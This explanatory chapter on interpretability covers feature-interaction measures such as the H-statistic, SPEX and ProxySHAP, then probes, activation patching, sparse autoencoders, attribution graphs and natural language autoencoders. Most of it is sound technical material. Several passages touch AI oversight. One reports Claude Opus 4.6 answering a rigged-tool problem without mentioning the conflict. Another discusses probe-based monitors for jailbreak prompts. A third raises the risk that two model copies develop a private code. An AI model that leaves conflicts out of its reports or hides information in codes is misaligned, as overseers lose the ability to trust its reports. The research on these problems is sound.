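Whether features interact also depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a bank estimates the log-odds of repayment, log(p / (1 − p)), as −4 + 2·x2 + 2·x3, where x2 and x3 are each 1 if a fact about the applicant is true and 0 if it is false. On this scale, each true fact adds 2 regardless of the other. The corresponding probabilities are 2% if neither fact is true, 12% if one is and 50% if both are. Either fact adds 10 percentage points when the other is false and 38 when the other is true, so the two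 facts interact on the probability scale.

A cut-off can also create an interaction. If the lender approved scores of 2 or more, a job alone would be enough for a loan, and so would a long credit history with savings. The job would then interact with the other two facts in the decision, though not in the score.

### Joint effects across the population

Functional decomposition writes a model as a constant plus a separate effect for each feature, a joint effect for each pair, and so on for larger groups. Friedman calculates these effects from partial dependence. The analyst computes the partial dependence on both features together, shifts it so that its average is zero, and subtracts the similarly shifted curve for each feature alone. The remainder is the pair's interaction. For three features, the analyst also subtracts the interactions of all the pairs. The loan model becomes

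f = 1.75 + 2·(x1 − ½) + 1.5·(x2 − ½) + 1.5·(x3 − ½) + 3·(x2 − ½)·(x3 − ½)

The last term is always 0.75 or −0.75. It accounts for 21% of the variance of the scores, the part that the linear surrogate in the fourth section could not reproduce.

The H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), turns this into a number for each pair:

H² = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ²

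PDⱼₖ is the joint partial dependence of features j and k, and PDⱼ and PDₖ are their separate partial dependences. All three are shifted to average zero and evaluated at the values of applicant i. H² is the share of the pair's joint effect that the separate effects don't explain. For credit history and savings, the joint effect is 2.25 for people with both and −0.75 for everyone else. The sum of the separate effects is 1.5 for people with both, 0 for people with one and −1.5 for people with neither. The joint effect and the sum differ by 0.75 in every case, so H² is the mean squared difference, 0.5625, divided by the mean squared joint effect, 1.6875, which is one third. H² is 0 for the job paired with either credit history or savings.

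A second version compares one feature with all the others at once, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) explains. It gives 0.21 for both credit history and savings, and 0 for the job. An analyst with many features can use it to find which ones interact at all, then test only those in pairs.

*Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020), an overview for banks, warns that H² can be high for two features that hardly matter, because H² is a ratio of two sums, and both are then close to zero. This probably explains a result in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), where the H-statistic missed a simulated interaction between x1 and x2 and ranked two pairs of irrelevant features first. Multiplying H² by the variance of the joint effect avoids this problem because it gives the interaction's actual size.

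Correlated features can also make H² misleading. If credit history and savings match for 98% of applicants, H² for the unchanged loan formula falls from 0.33 to 0.02, because nearly everyone has both a good credit history and savings, or neither. An auditor who saw 0.02 might wrongly conclude that the model simply adds the effects of the two features.

There is no agreed threshold for calling an interaction strong based on H². *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that H² can exceed 1 and that estimates from a subsample may be unstable. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes how Friedman and Popescu judge the size of H² by generating artificial data without interactions and seeing how large H² gets by chance. An outside auditor can't do this because it requires retraining the model.

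### Joint effects in one prediction

For a single applicant, an analyst can measure the interaction of two features with four model runs:

difference = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)

The two numbers in each bracket show whether the first and second features, respectively, are present. The other features keep the applicant's values. For A's credit history and savings, the result is 5 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 3. The calculation is the same for B if the analyst adds the savings that B lacks.

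A negative difference means the features partly substitute for each other. In the earlier example of a sentence rated for positivity, the rating was 0.95 with both "good" and "beautiful", about 0.9 with only one of them and 0.49 with neither, so the difference is about −0.35.

The difference can change with the other features. The Shapley interaction index averages it over every set T of the remaining features, with weights that depend only on the size of T:

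φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |T|! · (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · differenceᵢⱼ(T)

The related Banzhaf index gives every set the same weight. For A, both indices give an interaction of 3 between credit history and savings against a zero baseline, because the difference is 3 with or without the job.

We can't add these 3 points to A's ordinary Shapley values, because the total would be 2 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 8 and A's score is 5. Versions such as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap recalculate the separate effects so that everything adds up to 5. They give A 2 points for the job, 3 for credit history and savings together, and nothing for either of those alone, which completely describes how the bank reached the score.

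The baseline matters here too. The table compares the zero baseline with the whole population, and the population rows use the terms of the decomposition above.

| | Baseline score | Job | Credit history | Savings | Credit history and savings together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from zero | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| A, from the population | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 5 |
| B, from the population | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 2 |

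The last row explains B's Shapley value of 0.375 for credit history, from the fifth section. A long history adds 0.75 on average, but B loses 0.75 because the history comes without savings. The Shapley value is the first amount minus half of the second, so it hides the fact that B's credit history helps less without savings.

### Second derivatives and the trouble with ReLU

An analyst with access to gradients may be able to find interactions without changing features in pairs. In a smooth model, two features interact wherever the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xⱼ∂xₖ is not zero, since it measures how fast the slope for one feature changes as the other increases. For the product formula 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, the mixed derivative for credit history and savings is 3 everywhere, which correctly shows that they interact.

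For the actual network, 2·x1 + 3·ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1), the second derivative is 0 for applicant A. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks. The slopes are constant within each piece, so every second derivative is 0 there, and at a kink it doesn't exist. The interaction between x2 and x3 occurs only at the kink, so the second derivative can't measure it.

A common remedy is to replace each ReLU with softplus, a curve that rounds off the kink. The mixed derivative then depends on how sharply the curve bends. At a sharpness of 1, which is a gentle bend, it is 0.59 for A and 0.75 for B. At a sharpness of 10, it is 0.001 for A and 7.5 for B, although the sharper curve is closer to the real network.

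*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* applies Integrated Gradients twice instead. The first pass gives A's credit history 1.5 points. This attribution is also a function of the input, so a second pass can divide it between the features. Credit history itself gets 0.98 of the 1.5 points and savings gets 0.52 on the loan network, while each gets 0.75 on the product formula. Integrating along a path avoids the problem with the kink, but it splits the joint effect again, and does so differently for the two formulas. If the analyst already suspects that a pair interacts, the four model runs are simpler and give the full joint effect of 3 points.

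### Too many combinations to try

Finding interactions that nobody suspects is harder. A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples. Removing each pair once would take about half a million model runs and would still measure each pair's effect in only one context.

One shortcut is to test only promising pairs. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses attributions to pick candidate features and then estimates Shapley interactions among them. This can miss features that can substitute for each other. A filter based on occlusion might discard both "good" and "beautiful" even though they interact.

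SPEX (Spectral Explainer) searches all combinations of features without trying them one by one. It assumes that only a few of the possible interactions affect the output much, a property called sparsity, and that each of these involves a small number of features.

The method represents the output for each mask (a choice of which features to keep) as a sum with one coefficient F(S) for every set S of features:

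f(mask) = Σ F(S) · (−1)^(number of features in S that the mask keeps)

This is a Fourier transform for yes-or-no inputs. For the loan model, the coefficient is 1.75 for the empty set, −1 for the job, −0.75 each for credit history and savings, and 0.75 for the two together. The other three coefficients are zero. These numbers match the population rows of the table above, apart from their signs. SPEX has to find the few large coefficients among the 2ⁿ possible for n inputs.

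The method starts by running the model on a structured set of masks, usually 256. That is too few to separate the coefficients, so the transform of the results produces 256 bins, each containing the sum of many coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one large coefficient. The analyst then knows the approximate size of that coefficient but not which features it belongs to.

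To find which features each coefficient belongs to, SPEX reruns the model on the same masks with certain features switched from kept to removed or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if an odd number of its features are switched. In the loan model, switching savings changes the sign of the coefficients for savings and for the pair of savings and job, but not the coefficient for job alone. Switching each feature separately would identify every coefficient, but an input of 1,000 words would need 1,000 repetitions.

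Error-correcting codes recover a message from a noisy signal. SPEX takes its switches from one of these, a BCH code, so that the pattern of signs encodes the set of features. Small coefficients in the same bin act as noise and flip some of the signs, but the decoder can correct a limited number of these errors. For an input of about 1,000 words, 55 switched versions of each mask are enough.

SPEX does this with three independent sets of masks. When it identifies a coefficient, it subtracts that coefficient from the bins that contain it in all three sets. This may leave another bin with only one large coefficient, which the decoder can then identify. SPEX repeats these steps until it finds no new coefficients. The recovered coefficients form a surrogate model, and simple formulas convert them into Shapley or Banzhaf interactions.

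Three sets of 256 masks in 56 versions require 43,008 model runs for a text of about 1,000 words. Each run must return a number, such as the score for a class or the probability of the original answer.

### How well SPEX works

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and on two sets of reading questions, DROP and HotpotQA. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The table shows R² on 10,000 random masks per input.

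| Data | Features per input | SPEX | LIME | Best method that tries every interaction up to a chosen size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 16 to 31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews | 1,024 to 2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | Not feasible |
| DROP | 32 to 63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512 to 1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.46 | Not feasible |
| HotpotQA | 8 to 15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
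| HotpotQA | 64 to 127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | Not feasible |

SPEX beats LIME in every comparison, but by much less on long inputs, which it was built for. The test also somewhat favours SPEX, because it uses random masks that remove about half of the text, while LIME gives most weight to masks that remove little. The results are therefore less useful than they appear for someone who wants to know what changing two or three words would do.

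GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, was given a trivial version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle.

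Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* that replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, while replacing all four words with synonyms reduced the failure rate to almost zero. This supports the explanation, though replacing four words changes more of the puzzle than replacing one. Replacing every subset of the four words would be a stronger test and would need only 16 versions of the prompt.

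SPEX can fail if many interactions matter at once, because most bins then contain several large coefficients and the decoder can't separate them. The settings in these tests also suit interactions of up to about five features, so SPEX may miss larger ones.

### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs per explanation are too many for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by about a factor of ten by assuming that interactions are hierarchical. If three words have a large joint coefficient, pairs of those words usually have large coefficients too. To check this, they ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images until its surrogate reached an R² above 0.9. They then took the sets of features with the largest coefficients and removed one feature at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the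 largest.

Whether a model is hierarchical depends partly on how one measures effects. The loan model is perfectly hierarchical when measured by Fourier coefficients, because credit history and savings each have a nonzero coefficient of their own. It is not hierarchical when measured against a zero baseline, because the two features have an effect of 3 together but no effect individually.

ProxySPEX runs the language model on randomly masked inputs and trains boosted trees to predict the outputs. Trees suit hierarchical interactions because they split on one feature at a time. For example, a tree can split on credit history because it matters on average, then split on savings only in the branch where savings matter. An exact formula then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients, and ProxySPEX keeps the largest. About 200 were enough for the reviews and captions. ProxySPEX can also refit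 these coefficients to the original outputs if that improves predictions.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on 20 film reviews and on 50 examples each from HotpotQA, DROP and a set of captioned images. The inputs had 60 to 512 features. They allowed 2 to 8 times n·log₂(n) runs for n features, which is 4,096 to 16,384 runs for a review of 256 words. ProxySPEX matched the outputs about 15% to 25% better than a sparse linear model, and it kept improving with more runs after the linear model had stopped. SPEX was competitive with the linear model only with the larger numbers of runs. For equally faithful explanations, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on the reviews and five times as fast on the images. These speedups are smaller than the tenfold reduction in runs because training the trees takes time.

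The trees in ProxySPEX do badly when features have a joint effect but smaller subsets of them have none. Suppose a lender approves applicants who meet exactly one of two conditions, and neither condition alone changes the average approval rate. Splitting on either condition alone then doesn't improve a tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness with artificial functions made only of ten random five-way interactions. Analysts should check how well the trees predict outputs for new masks before using any interaction from ProxySPEX.

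### Correcting the trees

Any interaction that ProxySPEX reports is an interaction in the trees, and the trees may differ from the model. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address this with a method called ProxySHAP. It uses the fact that interaction indices are additive:

interaction in the model = interaction in the trees + interaction in the trees' errors

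ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly, with a formula that stays fast for deep trees. It estimates the second part from the same model runs. This correction removes the bias but adds noise, which grows quickly with the number of features and the size of the interactions. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹ for interactions of k features. With 1,000 words, the second condition requires many more than 1,000 runs for pairs and many more than a million for triples.

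Researchers compared estimated interactions with exact ones where they could calculate them, a more direct test than predicting outputs. Across 54 datasets, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions. Many of the models for tabular data in these tests were boosted trees, which may favour a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP's advantage also held for neural networks. On 200 captioned images, ProxySHAP's correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving it. ProxySHAP without the correction therefore seems the best starting point for long inputs.

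### When to look for interactions and how to show them

Many users don't need to find interactions. For applicant B, running the model once with savings added is enough. The adviser needs the interaction because the advice will go to many people, and telling someone with no credit history to save would be a mistake. Interactions are also essential when a task requires combining information, such as matching a claim to evidence or drawing an answer from two documents.

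An analyst with no particular pair of features in mind can quickly check for interactions by fitting a linear surrogate and measuring its R² on new masks or new rows. If the surrogate explains nearly all the variation in the model's output, interactions can account for little of it. For the loan model it explains 79%, which is low enough to justify a search. With up to about 15 features, the analyst can run all the combinations, at most 32,768 of them.

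An interaction score is a poor way to present the result. As *VINE* (2019) points out, such scores show that an interaction exists and how strong it is, but not where in a feature's range it occurs or what shape it has. The sign can also mislead. If the bank recorded "no savings" instead of "savings", the interaction with credit history would change from 3 to −3, even though the bank would treat people the same way.

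For two yes-or-no facts, a small table of average scores is clearer:

| | No savings | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Short or no credit history | 1 | 1 |
| Long credit history | 1 | 4 |

The adviser can read the answer from the bottom row or from the sentence "Savings add 3 points for people with a long credit history and nothing for anyone else." For graded features, a plot can show the interaction with one line for each of a few values of the second feature.

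For text, the analyst can mark the interacting words together and show the output with each one removed and with all of them removed. Kang and colleagues concede that going through interactions by hand is slow, and a list of 200 coefficients is no easier to understand than the model's behaviour. Most readers will probably check no more than three or four interactions, each shown with the outputs that demonstrate it.

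## Explanations from a network's internal activations

In the loan network, the interaction between credit history and savings takes place in one hidden unit:

h = ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1)

This unit is 1 when both facts are true of an applicant and 0 otherwise, and the score is 2·x1 + 3·h. The application form has no column for "has both", so the network forms this concept from the existing columns. Credit history and savings affect the score only through this unit. Larger networks form more abstract concepts. For example, an analyst can often tell from a language model's activations whether the user intends harm, even though no single word in the prompt records this.

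Grad-CAM also uses activations, but mainly to locate evidence in an image, while the methods below are meant to show what the activations represent.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. The analyst collects inputs with and without the concept, runs the network on each, and records the activations a of one layer. The analyst then fits weights w and a constant b so that

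p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·a + b)))

is close to 1 when the concept is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Accuracy on held-out inputs shows how much information about the concept the layer contains.

Suppose an analyst trains a probe to read credit history from h. The most accurate probe predicts a long history when h is 1 and a short one when h is 0. It is right for six of the eight applicants, or 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, and wrong for the two with a long history and no savings. A probe for savings is also right 75% of the time, and a probe for having both a long history and savings is always right. An analyst who tried only the first probe might wrongly conclude that h stands for credit history, so it is useful to test rival concepts before naming a unit.

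Probe accuracy also depends on the data. If credit history and savings match for 98% of applicants, the probe for credit history is right 99% of the time, although the network hasn't changed.

Even perfect probe accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the information. Suppose the network had a second hidden unit, k, that copied credit history (x2), and the score gave k a weight of 0. A probe could read credit history from k without error, but k would have no effect on anyone's score. To find out whether a network uses the information, the analyst has to measure how the output depends on the activation.

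### Concept activation vectors

Been Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in 2018 to measure this dependence with gradients. An analyst who wonders whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras collects pictures of stripes and random other pictures. A linear probe that separates the two groups gives a direction v in the layer's activations, which is the concept activation vector. For each zebra photograph, the analyst computes

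sensitivity = v · ∂f/∂a

where f is the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs with a positive sensitivity. The analyst repeats this with different random pictures, and also with directions fitted to random pictures alone, to check that the result isn't due to chance.

In the loan network, the slope of the score with respect to h is 3 for every applicant, and the probe for credit history gives h a positive weight, so the TCAV score for credit history is 1. At k the slope is 0, so no sensitivities would be positive, and TCAV would show that the network ignores k. But savings and "has both" also get a score of 1 at h, so TCAV doesn't show which of the three h represents. TCAV also counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so the score would still be 1 if the slope at h were 0.003 instead of 3.

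### Activation patching

Activation patching tests a component by changing its activation. The analyst runs the network on two inputs, saves the component's activation from the first run, and copies it into the second run, which otherwise proceeds as usual.

Copying the value of hidden unit h from applicant A's run into B's raises B's score from 2 to 5, so h accounts for the whole difference between their scores. Copying k from A would not change B's score, and neither would copying it from someone without a long credit history.

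The result of patching depends on the pair of inputs, much as an attribution depends on its baseline. The job adds 2 points to both A's and B's scores, so patching between these two applicants can't show its effect.

The direction of copying can also matter. Suppose the network contained two copies of h, each worth 1.5 points. Copying one from A into B's run would raise B's score to 3.5 and get B the loan. Copying one from B into A's run would lower A's score to 3.5, and A would still get the loan. An analyst who tried only the second experiment might conclude that neither unit affects the decision. In the same way, occlusion missed the effect of "beautiful" because of the word "good".

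Patching takes one run for each component. A language model with 40 layers and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 40,000 combinations of layer and token to test. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (activation in A's run − activation in B's run) · ∂f/∂a in B's run

For h this gives (1 − 0)·3 = 3, which is exact because the score is linear in h. The estimate is less reliable if the network is nonlinear between the component and the output. If the analyst applies it to savings instead of h, the estimated effect is 0 because common software reports a slope of 0 for B, but the true effect is 3. The approximation is useful for shortlisting components, which the analyst can then test by real patching.

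### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV need someone to name a concept first, and patching finds a component that matters but doesn't show what it represents. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces a list of candidate concepts without labels.

Interpreting units one by one rarely works, because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Suppose a lender's text model stores the purpose of a loan in two units, as (1, 0) for a mortgage, (0, 1) for a car and (−1, −1) for a holiday. The first unit responds to both mortgages and holidays. Three latents, one for each purpose, describe the same activations more clearly, and most applications activate only one of them.

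An SAE learns such a description from examples. It computes the latents z from an activation a, then uses them to rebuild the activation:

z = σ(a·W₁ + b₁)

â = z·W₂ + b₂

Here σ sets low values to 0, and each row of W₂ is the direction that one latent adds to the activation. Training minimises

|a − â|² + λ · (number of active latents)

so the SAE has to rebuild activations accurately with few latents at a time. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe a common alternative that keeps only the K largest latents and sets the rest to 0. Google DeepMind's published SAEs for its Gemma 2 models have between about 16,000 and a million latents per layer.

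People can't label that many latents by hand, so a language model usually compares texts that strongly activate a latent with texts that don't, and proposes a description of what the first group has in common.

An analyst can also steer a model by raising the activation of one latent during a run, and then observe the text that follows. Anthropic used a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to build a chatbot that kept mentioning the bridge.

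### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs (2025) show how latents combine to produce one output. The researchers first train transcoders, relatives of SAEs that use a few latents to predict a later layer's output from an earlier layer. They then run a prompt and hold the attention weights fixed, so that each active latent has a linear effect on later latents, which they measure with gradients. These effects become the links of a graph from the words of the prompt to the next word of the answer. The researchers remove weak links, group similar latents, and test the resulting explanation by changing latents in the original model.

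Peng and colleagues recount two of the findings. After a model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, which suggests that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance. When a model added 36 and 59, one latent represented a units digit of 5 and another represented sums of about 40 plus about 50, and together they gave 95.

In the more recent *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the attribution graph, a latent for "ends in 91" that was active on the original question outweighed one for "ends in 92" on the tool's result.

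A graph of active latents can omit what a user most wants to know. In the loan network, A's graph links credit history and savings to h, and h to 3 points of the score. B's graph contains only the job and its 2 points, because h is inactive in B's run. This graph correctly describes how B's score arose, but it omits the savings, which B needs to know about. Patching from A's run reveals the role of savings because it compares B with someone who got the loan.

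| Method | Data | Computation | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Inputs labelled for one concept | One run per input and a quick fit | Global, though the probe can also score one input |
| TCAV | Examples of the concept, random examples and inputs from one class | One run per example, plus a backward pass per input from the class | Global, for one class |
| Activation patching | A pair of contrasting inputs | One run per component | Per-input, or global if averaged over many pairs |
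| Attribution patching | The same | Two runs and one backward pass for all components | The same |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large body of unlabelled text or images | Heavy training once, then little more than one run per input | Both |
| Attribution graph | One prompt, plus trained transcoders | Heavy training once, then many backward passes per graph | Per-input |

Published SAEs save the analyst the training, but they exist for only some models.

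### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

Several studies in 2025 tested whether latents help with practical tasks and mostly found that simpler tools did better. Latents should help if they match the concepts a network uses. For example, a classifier built on a few meaningful latents might be less likely than an ordinary probe to learn spurious patterns in its training data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, with new jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) and new harmless disguises. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

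A linear probe on the ordinary activations scored above 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together did well on prompts like the training ones but noticeably worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap with the linear probe.

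The SAE did help the team find a mistake in their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the SAE too. The team still gave SAE research a lower priority, citing this result and similar ones elsewhere.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a much broader test with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising basketball players' names or front-page headlines. They tested whether adding SAE probes to a choice of five standard kinds of classifier improved performance. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and measured it on test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance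 was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

They also tried conditions that should favour SAEs. They reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, and mislabelled up to half of the examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

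A weak baseline can exaggerate the advantage of SAE probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token of each text, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probe could use its largest value anywhere in the text but the ordinary probe still used only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when they also allowed a baseline that could draw on the whole text.

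*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models. Each concept had 144 training examples written by language models. The methods were tested on detecting a concept in a text and on steering the model to include it in an answer. A language model rated each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall rating was the harmonic mean of the three, so a gibberish answer scored 0.

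| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not tested |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

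The linear probe's results again show the difference between information that is present in a network and information the network uses. The probe's direction detects concepts almost as well as any method, but pushing activations along it hardly steers the model. Word counts, which don't involve the network, detect the concepts nearly as well as the probe, so a probe's accuracy means little without such a baseline.

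Gradient methods did worse than guessing at detecting concepts. Gradient times input scored 0.246 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.426. These methods aren't normally used for detection, so Wu and colleagues had to attach a classifier to the activations and treat each token's attribution as a sign of the concept.

In a partial reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) suspected that the published labels were at fault. They matched latents of Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users give their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. In AxBench, LoRA had scored 0.58 to 0.60 on this model, and the SAEs only 0.14 to 0.19.

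Prompting still worked better, and it also improved with the new labels, probably because they were simpler. The comparison with AxBench favors SAEs, since Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the latents that matched a tag well, while AxBench chose its concepts in advance. Their selected latents beat random ones even with the old published labels, so part of the gain comes from the selection. The study shows that some latents strongly and predictably affect a model's output, but not that an SAE will contain a good latent for whatever concept a user needs.

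### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think they come from tasks that don't suit SAEs. In detection and steering, the researcher names a concept in advance, so a method that learns from labelled examples has an advantage. SAEs are more useful when the researcher wants to find out which concept satisfies some condition.

In their main example, the researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the latents that best predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model label those latents. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests get more engagement. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. Another study applied SAEs to human ratings of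 chatbot answers and found that raters often preferred toxic responses.

Peng and colleagues also explain why unreliable latents do less damage when researchers use them to form hypotheses. After using a latent to form a hypothesis about protests, a researcher can mark which headlines mention protests and test the hypothesis without the SAE. This test can correct for headlines the latent missed. A monitor that relies on a latent to detect harmful prompts has no such second step, so it misclassifies a prompt whenever the latent does.

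This distinction seems a sensible guide to when an SAE is worth trying, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on known concepts. Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing the results, and they developed the main method themselves. Researchers can also make discoveries with simple tools. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE latent for punctuation separated the two, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found the same flaw by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at where it responded most. However, they already knew what to look for, and the probe gives one mixed signal instead of the separate latents that an SAE gives them to inspect.

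An auditor who suspects that a bank's text model uses gender should start with a probe and then change the activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a good option when the auditor has no particular suspicion.

### Lost information, unstable dictionaries and wrong labels

An SAE never rebuilds activations perfectly, and the missing part can matter. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals, AUROC fell by 0.048 on new prompts, or 0.039 after further training on chat data. It fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts, so an average over familiar data would not have shown most of the loss.

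Lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee better latents either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Their paper compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from the newer ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features and found that they recovered only 9% of those features.

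When steering, analysts can avoid some of the damage by keeping the part of the activation that the SAE missed. Jørgensen and Hansen compute the error a − â, change one latent, rebuild the activation, and add the error back, so the network receives its original activation with only the intended change. This helps with experiments but doesn't explain what the missing part contains.

A second problem is that different dictionaries can describe the same activations. Suppose a layer stores credit history and savings as two numbers, x2 and x3. An SAE could use one latent for each fact. It could also use three latents, one each for people with only a long credit history, only savings, or both. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation exactly. The first averages 1 active latent per applicant and the second 0.75, so the penalty on active latents favours the second. Its savings latent is off for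 everyone who has both savings and a long credit history. Researchers call this absorption, because a more specific latent has absorbed part of a general one. An analyst who labelled the latent "has savings" would miss about half of the people with savings.

The random starting point of training also affects which features an SAE learns. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. It also cites a proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, which builds each latent's direction from averages of real activations so that separate training runs agree more closely. Smith and colleagues report that another design, the Matryoshka SAE, substantially reduces absorption. Until such designs are shown to be reliable, an analyst should train a second SAE and check that an important latent appears in both, or confirm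 the finding with a method that doesn't use an SAE.

Labels are another source of error. Kantamneni and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to label latents. It described one as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but they found that this latent identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989. Another latent, for mentions of living rooms, scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't respond to the French phrase. The AxBench results suggest that bad labels are common, since choosing latents with labelled examples instead of published labels raised detection scores from 0.695 to 0.917.

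To test a label, researchers usually give it to a language model, have the model predict how active the latent will be on new texts, and score the label by comparing the predictions with the real values. Smith and colleagues point out that averaging these scores over all latents can mislead, because an SAE could have thousands of clear latents for rare pairs of words and a few incomprehensible ones that account for most of the activity on every text. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often it is active. The labels that Jørgensen and Hansen took from users' tags don't require a language model, but they cover only topics that people have tagged.

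### Turning activations into text

Even an accurate list of latents takes work to interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that SAEs and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves" and introduces a method that produces ordinary sentences instead of a list of latents.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries of the text that led to each activation. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the first copy for descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, while the second copy learns to reconstruct better. The reconstructions explain 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after the first stage and 60%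 to 80% after the second.

Training needs no labelled concepts, but it involves two large models, and the first copy must write several paragraphs for each explanation. An explanation covers one activation at one token, so the method is mainly useful for questions about individual inputs, though averaging over many tokens or transcripts can answer global questions.

The two copies could develop a private code, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the descriptions mean what they seem to mean. In a test for this, paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in their ordinary meaning.

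They also used five tests in which they knew what information an activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, but some gains were small. On one classification test, Opus 4.6's NLA improved only from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability came from the initial training on summaries.

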